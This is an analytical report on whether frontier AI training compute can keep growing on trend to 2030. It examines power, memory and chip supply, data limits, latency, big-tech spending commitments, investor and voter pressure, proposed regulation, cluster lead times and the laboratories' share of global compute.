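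The assumption that training runs will get longer now looks doubtful. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, cites reports that the largest runs have settled at around two months. Developers avoid very long runs because a competitor who starts later, with better methods and chips, may overtake them. If runs stay as short as Llama's, the same calculation gives 17 GW instead of 6. In August 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body for the power industry, forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. They did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much.

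The 2024 estimate of supply started from the capacity of all US data centres, about 40 GW. At 15% growth a year, this would reach 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the largest company would hold a third of the AI capacity and could devote 80% of its share to one training run, which gives about 8 GW. With uncertainty in every input, the estimate ranged from 2 to 45 GW.

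A single campus would probably have only 1 to 5 GW of power, so a developer wanting 8 GW would have to spread the training run over several sites. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre. Sites need to exchange results only once per batch of training data, and a signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel round an 11,000 km loop of fibre linking the main US hubs. Epoch AI therefore did not expect distance to be the limiting factor. The extra fibre also costs little compared with the chips.

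AI's power supply has since grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts AI data centre capacity worldwide at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. In its work with the power institute, Epoch AI used a US share of half. At that share, the United States would already have had half of the 30 GW projected for 2030. Epoch AI now considers more than 50 GW by 2030 plausible. Anthropic, which has an interest in faster construction, said in July 2025 that the US industry would need at least that much by 2028.

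The share of power available for training now looks smaller than the 80% Epoch AI assumed. In 2025 Epoch AI found that AI power use was split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If the largest company has a third of 50 GW and trains with a third of that, it has 5.6 GW for its largest run. By the steps above, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about seven months, and a two-month run would reach only about 5 × 10²⁸. A developer could devote more power to training by using new clusters for training first and serving customers with them later, which is why Epoch AI chose 80%.

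Construction is also running late. *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026), from the research institute NYU DRI, reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation. The utility AEP Ohio had paused all new data centre connections. Electrical transformers took four or five years to arrive, but Epoch AI had assumed up to two years. A transformer ordered in late 2026 might come too late for a training run in 2030.

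Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that power would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, even if developers had to pay for all the new plants themselves. A company that can afford the chips can therefore probably afford its own gas plant, but it will still need transformers and permits.

### Chip production

AI chips need logic wafers, which contain the circuits that do the arithmetic; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data; and advanced packaging, which joins the two. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs the equivalent of about 16 million H100s for six months. In 2024 Epoch AI expected chip output to grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited by packaging and memory. Its middle estimate was that one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a training run in 2030, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

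Packaging has grown at the top of that range or slightly above it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry figures that Epoch AI collected. The market researcher TrendForce, cited in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, expects 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026. That would be about a ninefold increase in three years, slightly more than the eightfold increase that doubling every year would give.

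Memory then became the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the change to 2025, when US designers began making chips with much more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and all three had effectively sold out. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

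In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers already used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, so they could get little more by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI concluded from these shares that the two inputs had held back production. The same companies used only about 12% of advanced logic, much of which goes into phones and computers, and they could get more of it by paying more. Logic should become scarcer as AI chips move to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process, where they will compete with other products for capacity.

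Despite the shortages, the compute stock is growing fast enough to support the 2024 conclusion. Epoch AI counted about 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. If the stock grew 2.3x a year, it would pass 400 million by the end of 2029. A two-month training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 48 million, or about 11% of the total. That is a large share for one model, but a leading company might well control that much.

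The longer-run trend of 4x to 5x a year is harder to sustain. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that the largest training runs used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while they lasted, which left room for them to grow faster than total capacity. If training compute grew 4x a year from there, capacity grew 2.3x, and runs stayed the same length, the share would reach 40% after five years. At 5x a year, it would exceed 100%. Epoch AI also noted in May 2026 that once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production does.

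### Data and latency

Larger models need more data as well as more chips. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens, or fragments of text, for each parameter. Under this rule, compute rises with the square of the data, because 30 times as much text requires 30 times as many parameters, and therefore 900 times as much compute. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens, some 30 times the largest training set known in 2024. A model trained on all of that text would have 25 trillion parameters and take 6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion operations, or 7.5 × 10²⁸, to train. Web text alone would therefore not support enough training compute to match the 2030 trend.

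Images, video and audio could make up the difference. Epoch AI estimated that all sources together would provide the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many tokens of text a picture or a second of video is worth to a model, and Epoch AI's guesses ran from 2 to 290.

Epoch AI acknowledges an objection to these figures in its notes. Models that activate only some of their parameters perform fewer operations on the same text than other models of the same total size. If they still need as much text as those models, they will run out of it at a tenth of the compute or less. Epoch AI left this out of its range because researchers understood such models poorly.

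Much therefore depends on synthetic data, meaning training material that AI models generate. Epoch AI excluded it from the 2024 ranges, but *AI in 2030* gives it as a main reason to expect continued growth, since the largest training runs might use up public human text before 2027. Reinforcement learning produces such data as the model practises. For its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers into trillions of tokens of practice. It is less certain how much training on checkable problems improves a model at work that is harder to check.

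Latency, the minimum time each step takes, limits how much a developer can speed up a training run by adding chips. Chips process the text in one batch in parallel, but they must update the model before they start the next batch. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards, and the chips exchange results at each layer. Bigger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they add little extra learning.

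For a model with 700 trillion parameters, Epoch AI's assumptions imply about 900 layers. At 120 microseconds per layer, each batch takes at least a tenth of a second. The model needs 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens each. Running them in sequence takes roughly nine months, the longest run Epoch AI considered, and uses 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Assuming slower links between servers and batches that grow with the model, Epoch AI put the limit at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. These figures are for pretraining. Reinforcement learning adds a further delay, because a model has to write out its answers token by token before it can learn from them, but latency is still the most distant of the four limits.

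### Which constraint is tightest

In 2024 Epoch AI ranked power as the tightest constraint on growth and chips as the second. In late 2026 memory looks tightest, at least until 2028, because three companies make nearly all of it and have none left to sell. Power is scarce in some places, but developers can look for another site, generate their own electricity or split a training run between locations. Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

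Others still expect power to be the main limit. TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* (2026) covers a study by the research firm Gartner, with a headline warning that power demands may halt AI advances within a few years. It is hard to tell whether memory or power will be the tighter limit in 2029 and 2030. New memory factories should be running by then, but some of the transformers and grid connections that developers order now may still not be in place.

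Power was also the main concern in a projection of the largest AI supercomputer. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and extended the trends. The leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors generate. Its buildings would add about $90 billion. The researchers thought the chips and the money were attainable, since 2 million chips would be between 1% and 27% of a year's production. But no industrial site had ever used that much power, so they expected developers to spread training over several locations.

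A machine of that size could just about carry out the run that Epoch AI described. Its peak speed would be 2 × 10²² operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, two months of training would reach about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic and training for six months would raise this to about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system of June 2026 would equal 500,000 H100s, use 600 megawatts and cost $14 billion, or about $20 billion with buildings. A first check is the Amazon site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana. Around that time it had the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s, about 1.1 GW of power and $35 billion in capital costs, according to Epoch AI. The site exceeded the projection on all three measures, but by more in power and cost than in computing capacity. One site is weak evidence, and the two sources count H100-equivalents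 somewhat differently. If later sites follow the same pattern, the system projected for 2030 will need more than the estimated 9 GW and $200 billion.

### From feasible to expected

The case that growth through 2030 is physically possible is fairly strong. Nobody has identified a barrier in power, chips, data or latency that would clearly keep training compute from growing on trend until then, and total power and chip output have grown faster than Epoch AI assumed in 2024. Epoch AI explicitly left out of its analysis the separate question of whether anyone will pay for a training run that large. It estimated that the chips would cost around $200 billion for a three-month run, or half that for a six-month run. Growth also depends on governments and local communities letting developers build.

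Companies do not always train the largest model their hardware allows, even when they have the money and permission, as the pause in very large models showed. Under the same physical limits, the largest model in 2030 could be trained with 10²⁸ FLOP or with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

*AI in 2030* goes further and predicts that growth will probably happen. Epoch AI treats the continuation of past trends as the default and looks for reasons to depart from it. It expects the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, and finds three kinds of reason for a deviation most credible:

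- Society may coordinate differently around AI, for example if investors lose confidence or governments regulate tightly.
- Chips, energy or other supplies for AI clusters may run short.
- The way companies develop AI may change fundamentally, for example if AI systems take over much of the research. This could speed growth up as well as slow it down.

Only the second of these is a physical constraint. The first is about willingness to pay and permission to build, which the 2024 analysis had set aside, and Epoch AI calls investment "a key uncertainty". Its case for continued investment is that AI developers' revenues had been growing about 3x a year, enough to reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, and that companies had already planned their next clusters, up to about 2028. After that, the forecast relies on a cycle in which more compute produces better models, which earn more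 revenue and attract more investment. The cycle has worked so far, but one disappointing generation of models could weaken every stage. Spending is also becoming harder to finance from current income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that by the end of 2026, five of the largest technology companies are on course to be spending more on capital investment than their operations bring in.

Shell's planners asked whether each oil exporter had both the means and the motive to supply what growth required. The feasibility studies cover means in detail but motives much less. If a planner gives physical feasibility an 80% chance, and continued funding and permission a 70% chance given feasibility, then growth has a 56% chance of staying on trend. These numbers are illustrative, but even 90% for each would give 81%, which falls short of "almost certainly" in Wack's sense.

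## How much spending is already committed and who could stop it

The part of AI's growth that is closest to fixed is the money companies have already spent or promised under contract. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, cites a Bloomberg count from late October 2026 that put the future spending commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at more than $3 trillion. That is over four times what the first four planned to invest in 2026, but it does not secure four years of growth, because the total combines equipment orders due soon with building leases that run for up to 30 years. It also includes spending on other things, such as Meta's consumer hardware and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. The total leaves out existing debt and leases already running, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 noted.

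### Installed chips, contracts and plans

The commitments differ in how far ahead they reach and in how easily a company could get out of them.

| Commitment | Size | How far ahead it reaches | What cancelling involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed | About 15 million H100-equivalents (late 2025) | Working life of the chips | Nothing left to cancel |
| Data centres and equipment not yet in service | $122.8 billion at Alphabet (June 2026) | About 2028 | Losing the money spent so far |
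| Contracts for components, energy and other purchases | $1.9 trillion at five companies (October 2026) | Mostly to 2030 at Alphabet | Renegotiation or termination fees |
| Leases that have not started | $1.3 trillion at five companies (October 2026) | Up to 30 years | Paying for unused space or finding another tenant |
| Announced plans | Over $1 trillion of capital expenditure in 2027 | One or two years | A new budget |

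Chips that are already running meet even the strict version of Wack's definition. By July 2026 the big technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure, according to *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026). A company in trouble could sell its chips, but the buyer would presumably run them, so the world's compute stock would stay the same. Most chips installed in 2026 will probably still work in 2030.

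The remaining spending on half-built data centres is less certain. Alphabet (2026) had $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service on 30 June 2026, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier. That was about eight months of capital expenditure at its second-quarter rate. Its data centre projects usually take several years, as it buys land, constructs buildings, and then installs servers and network equipment. The servers and network equipment make up about 60% of its technical infrastructure, so a company that stops once the building is finished can save more than half of the cost if it has not ordered the servers.

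Companies are increasingly committing to purchases in advance. Alphabet's purchase contracts with more than a year to run came to $72.5 billion for 2025, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). In June 2026 the total was $707.0 billion. By the end of September it had reached $924.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Most of the June total was for long-term agreements that reserve suppliers' future production, and Alphabet expects these agreements to run generally through 2030. Its energy contracts last until as late as 2054. They generally require it to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it doesn't use it, and they carry substantial termination fees.

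Such orders leave less for other buyers. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of all available memory capacity, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026). IDC expects phone and PC shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026 and again in 2027.

It is hard to tell how binding the contracts are. According to Axios, the bank Morgan Stanley in August 2026 counted $1.1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at seven companies, including the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom. Axios notes that the timing of the spending is unclear and that the companies could in theory renegotiate. While memory is scarce, a supplier might let one customer out of its contract and sell that customer's share to a phone maker. If several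 large customers wanted out at once, the supplier would have nobody else to sell to and more reason to insist on payment. The contracts would therefore matter most in a general slump, as long as the customers could still pay.

Leases bind companies for longer but secure less compute. Alphabet's unstarted leases, mainly for data centres, came to $85.2 billion in June 2026. They begin between 2026 and 2031 and have non-cancellable terms of one to 26 years. But a data centre lease usually provides a building with power, and the tenant decides later whether to fill it with new chips. The payments are also spread over many years. Unstarted data centre leases make up a little under half of Meta's commitments of more than $800 billion. If Meta paid $400 billion for these leases evenly over 25 years, it would pay $16 billion a year, about a ninth of its planned capital expenditure for 2026.

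Announced plans are the easiest to change, though companies have so far stuck to them or raised them. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) puts capital expenditure for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total of $740 billion is 80% more than the roughly $410 billion spent in 2025. Short-range forecasts of this spending have been accurate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and that companies spent $156.1 billion. The brief also gives a figure of over $1 trillion for 2027, but no contract obliges the companies to spend that much.

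### Two customers and a chain of loans

The cloud companies signed these contracts largely because they already had customers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the major cloud providers' roughly $2 trillion in unfilled orders, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla*. The same technology companies have invested in both laboratories, which helped the laboratories sign such large deals. If either laboratory could not raise its next round of funding, its cloud provider would lose revenue but still owe its own suppliers. The chips would probably still arrive. They would go to other users at lower prices or sit partly idle, and the provider's next order would be smaller.

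Rijo reports that Alphabet has also taken on other companies' risks through $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees. Alphabet would have to pay if, for example, the tenant of another company's data centre did not. Morgan Stanley points out that suppliers and developers can borrow against a large company's promise to pay and start building before it has paid anything. This adds capacity sooner, but lenders share the losses if plans change, and they may then lend less for the next round of construction.

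### Investors

Investors can slow growth by charging more for funding or refusing to provide it. They had little influence while the largest companies paid for everything out of income. That changed in 2026, when free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure, turned negative at Alphabet and Meta. Oracle's had turned negative earlier. Oracle expects positive free cash flow again in 2028 and plans to reduce its upfront costs through supplier financing and customer prepayments.

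Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter, while it invested $51.4 billion. It sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back no shares. The shortfall was partly due to timing, because changes in inventory, unpaid bills and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. But to meet its plan for the year, Alphabet needs to invest $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, more than its operations would have generated in the third quarter even without those items.

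Alphabet held $242.5 billion in cash and securities in mid-2026, enough to cover a shortfall of $25 billion a quarter for more than two years. Meta's free cash flow fell by 91% in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*, and was negative by October. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable older business to draw on, so a loss of investor confidence would probably affect them first.

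Shareholders had been complaining all year. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted the analyst Gil Luria describing their view as "you're investing all our money". Kataria (2026), in *Alphabet postQ*, reports that Alphabet's shares dipped despite strong revenue when the company raised its spending forecast in July.

The larger falls came in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, November 2026). Investors worried about financing, returns, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks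 Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, December 2026). Shares had not recovered by 4 December, when another drop left the Nasdaq at 24,187 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*, December 2026).

None of the five companies is known to have cut its plans in response. In July, Alphabet raised its forecast for 2026 and Meta raised the bottom of its range to $130 billion. This is limited evidence that they will keep to their plans, because both last reported results in late October, before the worst of the falls. The first real test of whether investors have changed the companies' plans will come in late January or early February, when companies usually announce spending for the new year with their results.

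### Voters

US voters went further than investors and rejected data centres outright. On 3 November 2026 they decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

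These votes limit compute directly, since chips need buildings and power, but each applies to only one place. A developer that loses a vote can try the next county or another country, so the effect is mostly delay, on top of delays in getting transformers and grid connections. Forty towns cannot stop growth in the compute stock, and their votes matter more as a signal to politicians with wider powers, because a state legislature or utility regulator could block many sites at once. A company that had already ordered its chips might then have more than it could power.

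### Governments and laboratories

Most current proposals to slow AI would restrict models and affect data centres only indirectly. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were concerned about AI systems doing AI research, which could speed up progress even with a fixed stock of chips.

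Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has made the most detailed proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

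Blocking a training run would limit training compute, but the waiting period would have a smaller effect. If each generation of models takes a year and uses five times the compute of the last, adding a full 90 days to each generation would slow growth from 5x to about 3.6x a year. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because staff could keep working on the next model without help from the new one. The company could also use its chips to serve customers during the wait.

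Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity limit would act somewhat like a limit on compute, because prediction error falls quite regularly as pretraining compute rises. But developers with better methods could reach the same perplexity with less compute and use the rest for reinforcement learning. Kaplan, of Anthropic, objected that the measure would push laboratories to do this.

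The strictest of these ideas in the US Congress is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028, after most of the data centres now under construction had opened.

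Anthropic put off its large pretraining run while its spending on compute kept rising, which shows that a laboratory can delay model development while still expanding its compute. A long or strict limit on models could still eventually reduce investment, because companies build data centres partly to sell better models than they have now. If they could not release those models, revenue would fall short of plans and investors would have another reason to withdraw.

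### Competition and demand

Many people in the industry think no company will cut its spending, because any that did would fall behind its competitors. "We're in a game of leapfrog now," the analyst Brent Thill said in February, according to Fortune. Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, compares the present to the early days of its cloud business, when the company invested for years before demand caught up. That business now earns more than $40 billion a quarter, although The Next Web points out that building it cost a fraction of what companies are spending on AI.

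Competition explains why a company would hesitate to stop alone, but it doesn't explain why the whole industry would continue. If lenders withdrew from the industry, every company would have to slow down, and none would fall behind the others. An agreement could have the same effect. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), which suggests that some leaders would accept a slower pace if their competitors did too. But the politics are difficult. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture".

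The case from demand is stronger. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) quantifies it by estimating how much text the world could generate if all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 ran one capable open model, Kimi K2.6. These 3.4 million chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. The lower figure is for requests that include very long documents or code. With new and better chips, this capacity is growing about 3.4x a year.

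Demand seems to be growing about 10x a year. The number of tokens Google processes has risen at roughly that rate, and an estimate of the total for all providers has risen at a similar rate. Software engineers are among the heaviest users. If every engineer who uses AI daily used as much as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need an estimated 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. At these growth rates, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples each year, so even if demand started at a tenth of supply, it would catch up in a little over two years.

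Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows the average size of the models that produce the tokens, and a smaller model needs much less computing power for the same amount of text. Token counts are also a poor measure of willingness to pay, because Google produces many tokens for search summaries that users see whether or not they asked for them.

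Revenue is better evidence. Google Cloud earned $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 82% more than a year earlier, and its operating profit roughly tripled to $8.8 billion. Customers are therefore paying for much more computing, even if some of them pay with money that the cloud companies invested in them. But the research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off, as Stanciuc reports. Strong demand for AI output also supports growth in the compute stock more than growth in the largest training run, because a company short of chips may prefer to use them for paying customers.

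### How many years the commitments secure

Alphabet gives the clearest timetable. If it spent the $924 billion in its purchase contracts evenly between October 2026 and the end of 2030, it would pay about $217 billion a year, slightly more than the top of its planned capital expenditure for 2026. This overstates its committed spending on computing over that period, because some of the money is for content licences or for energy after 2030. Some may also go into AI chips that Alphabet sells to others, though those chips still add to the world's compute stock. At most, Alphabet has contracted to keep spending at about its 2026 level through 2030, not to increase it.

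For the five companies together, the $1.9 trillion in purchase contracts can be set against the $740 billion that the four largest spenders planned to invest in 2026:

- If spending stayed at that level, the contracts would equal about two and a half years of it, up to the spring of 2029.
- If spending rose to $1 trillion a year in 2027 and stayed there, they would last until about the autumn of 2028.
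- If spending kept growing by 80% a year, they would run out early in 2028.

These figures are rough. The contract figure includes Oracle but the spending figure does not, which makes the contracts appear to cover more years of spending. Leaving out the leases makes them appear to cover fewer. The companies will also spread the payments over more years than these figures imply, so the contracts will cover much of the spending in 2027 and a shrinking share after that.

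The stock of AI computing power is almost certain to keep growing through 2028 unless a war or disaster stops chip production, because it can grow even when spending does not. Scenario writers can therefore treat that growth as a predetermined element. Existing commitments support rising spending for a shorter period, about one to two years from the end of 2026. They do not guarantee that the largest training run will grow, because no known contract requires a company to use its chips for larger runs. Growth in 2029 and 2030 depends mainly on orders that companies have not yet placed, most of which they will probably place in 2027 and 2028.

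## Why growth may slow without any shock

Compute growth could slow even if investors stay confident, voters accept new data centres and governments don't restrict AI laboratories. Training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 2.3x a year. Training compute outgrew the stock because developers trained for longer, put more of the available chips into each run and raised their budgets far faster than the economy grew. None of these trends can continue indefinitely. A slowdown between 2027 and 2030 may therefore be the predetermined element, and a scenario may need special assumptions to keep growth at the old rate.

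McKinsey's test, which projects a trend forward 25 years, could show that the trend must end but not when. Four more specific arguments about the date are based on estimates of how long each source of growth can last.

### Longer training runs

A developer can increase training compute without buying more chips by training for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs had grown 1.4x a year across 38 large language models released since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than 8.6 months make no economic sense, and that the trend would reach this limit around May 2027.

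The limit exists because chips and training methods keep improving. A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start training now or wait and use better chips and methods. Chip performance per dollar rises about 1.35x a year, and better methods make each operation about 3x as effective, so the same money buys roughly 4x as much effective training each year, or 2.7% more each week. A run of 8.6 months lasts 37 weeks, so starting it a week later loses 2.7% of the running time, which cancels out the gain. In a longer run, a week is a smaller fraction of the total, so waiting gains more than it loses. The best length in years is 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35), which is 0.71, or 8.6 months.

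Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster research would lower the limit. If methods improved 6x a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the same formula would give a limit of less than six months.

Developers seem to have stopped lengthening training runs well short of the limit. In a 2025 podcast with Sevilla, Yafah Edelman, who heads Epoch AI's data work, thought three to six months was reasonable, because a company still has to refine a model and turn it into a product after pretraining and doesn't want to wait half a year to begin. The largest runs have reportedly settled at about two months, less than GPT-4 took, so longer runs are probably no longer a source of growth.

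Dividing 5x annual growth by the 1.4x from longer runs leaves about 3.6x a year. Edelman's own estimate of what remains was lower, at 2.5x to 3x. Measured in orders of magnitude, longer runs supplied about a fifth of the 5x growth. Epoch AI's higher figure, a third, covers the period since 2018.

Developers can respond by using more chips at once. xAI trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster held between 100,000 and 200,000. Edelman thought that companies could keep up 5x annual growth for at least a couple of years by using entire clusters, but doubted that they would. Developers could also go back to lengthening runs. Going from two months to 8.6 months would multiply training compute by 4.3, nearly a year's growth at 5x, but they could do this only once.

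### Lead times

In September 2025, Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued instead that growth may slow because larger computing clusters take longer to build. A much larger cluster is enormously expensive and its returns are uncertain, so investors fund growth in stages and look at what each stage earns before funding the next. When a stage takes longer to build, the evidence on returns arrives later, and so does the next round of money.

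The estimated lead time for adding compute rises by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in scale. A laboratory can rent up to $30 million of compute almost at once, while buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. A data centre costing around $3 billion takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. At about $300 billion, the chip industry might need new factories, which take four to five years to build.

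OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that figure was growing 2.2x a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around the end of 2030, but Edelman and Ho's best guess was that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

The delay reaches five years, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, because the extra lead time applies to every stage of growth and the delays add up. Suppose each stage multiplies the stock by 2.2 and the first takes a year. About three stages make a tenfold increase, so each stage takes about four months longer than the one before.

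| Compute stock | Years needed at 2.2x a year | Years needed with longer lead times |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | 1 | 1.0 |
| $73 billion | 2 | 2.3 |
| $160 billion | 3 | 4.0 |
| $351 billion | 4 | 6.1 |
| $773 billion | 5 | 8.4 |
| $1 trillion | 5.3 | 9.3 |

If we count from September 2025, this reconstruction gives a date at the start of 2035. Growth falls to about 1.6x a year in the third stage and 1.4x in the fifth.

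The result depends heavily on the extra time per tenfold increase, a figure Edelman and Ho were not sure of. They also mention eight months and consider four plausible. In the same reconstruction, eight months would put the trillion-dollar cluster in late 2033, and four months would put it in 2032. Companies can also sometimes build much faster. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, though a project of that size typically takes up to two years.

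I think the weakest part of the argument is the assumption that investors wait for results. Long lead times do not slow growth if companies order the next data centre before the last one opens. Companies were doing this in 2026, as the growth in Alphabet's purchase contracts shows. Lead times will restrain growth more if lenders start asking for results first, as they may after the autumn's falls in share prices.

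Edelman and Ho applied their forecast to a laboratory's whole compute stock. They thought training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years, as laboratories moved more of their chips into training. That extension would end between September 2026 and September 2027.

### The laboratories' share of world compute

A few laboratories have been increasing their computing power faster than the supply of chips has grown, which they can do only while other users hold most of the chips. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long it takes for newly sold chips to be installed.

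Suppose the three laboratories' share of the world's AI compute was 25%, and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 2.5x. Their share then rises by a factor of 1.6 each year, from 25% to 40%, 64% and 102%, so they would need every AI chip in the world by the end of 2028. You's own example used a smaller gap between the growth rates. If OpenAI and Anthropic started at 20% and grew 4x a year against 3x for the world, they would reach about 80% within five years. The date when laboratories would need all the world's chips is therefore very sensitive to that gap.

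| Laboratories' growth per year | World growth per year | Years for a 25% share to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.5x | 2.9 |
| 4x | 3x | 4.8 |
| 3x | 2.5x | 7.6 |

In practice, the laboratories' share of chips would stop rising before 100%, because other companies need chips for recommendation systems, image generators and smaller language models. If the laboratories could get no more than 60%, the fastest case would end around late 2027. Counting more laboratories leaves even less room for growth. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents for those three plus Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory. There were 12 to 16 million in operation worldwide, so these five already had between 38% and 51%.

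In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the trend to continue until the two companies dominate. He reasons that they can outbid others because they earn more from each chip. According to the newsletter The AI Corner, Patel projects that world capacity, measured in gigawatts, will double each year while frontier laboratories' capacity triples each year, from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to 54 GW at the end of 2028.

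The starting figure looks like the capacity of one laboratory, since OpenAI alone had 1.9 GW. Two such laboratories would each have 54 GW in 2028, or 108 GW together. World AI capacity would be 240 GW if it doubled three times from 30 GW. The two laboratories would then have 45% of the power and probably more than half of the computing, because their chips would be newer. But 54 GW for one company is about as much as Epoch AI considered plausible for all AI in the United States by 2030. Limits on power or chip supply would probably slow this growth before the two companies had most of the world's AI computing.

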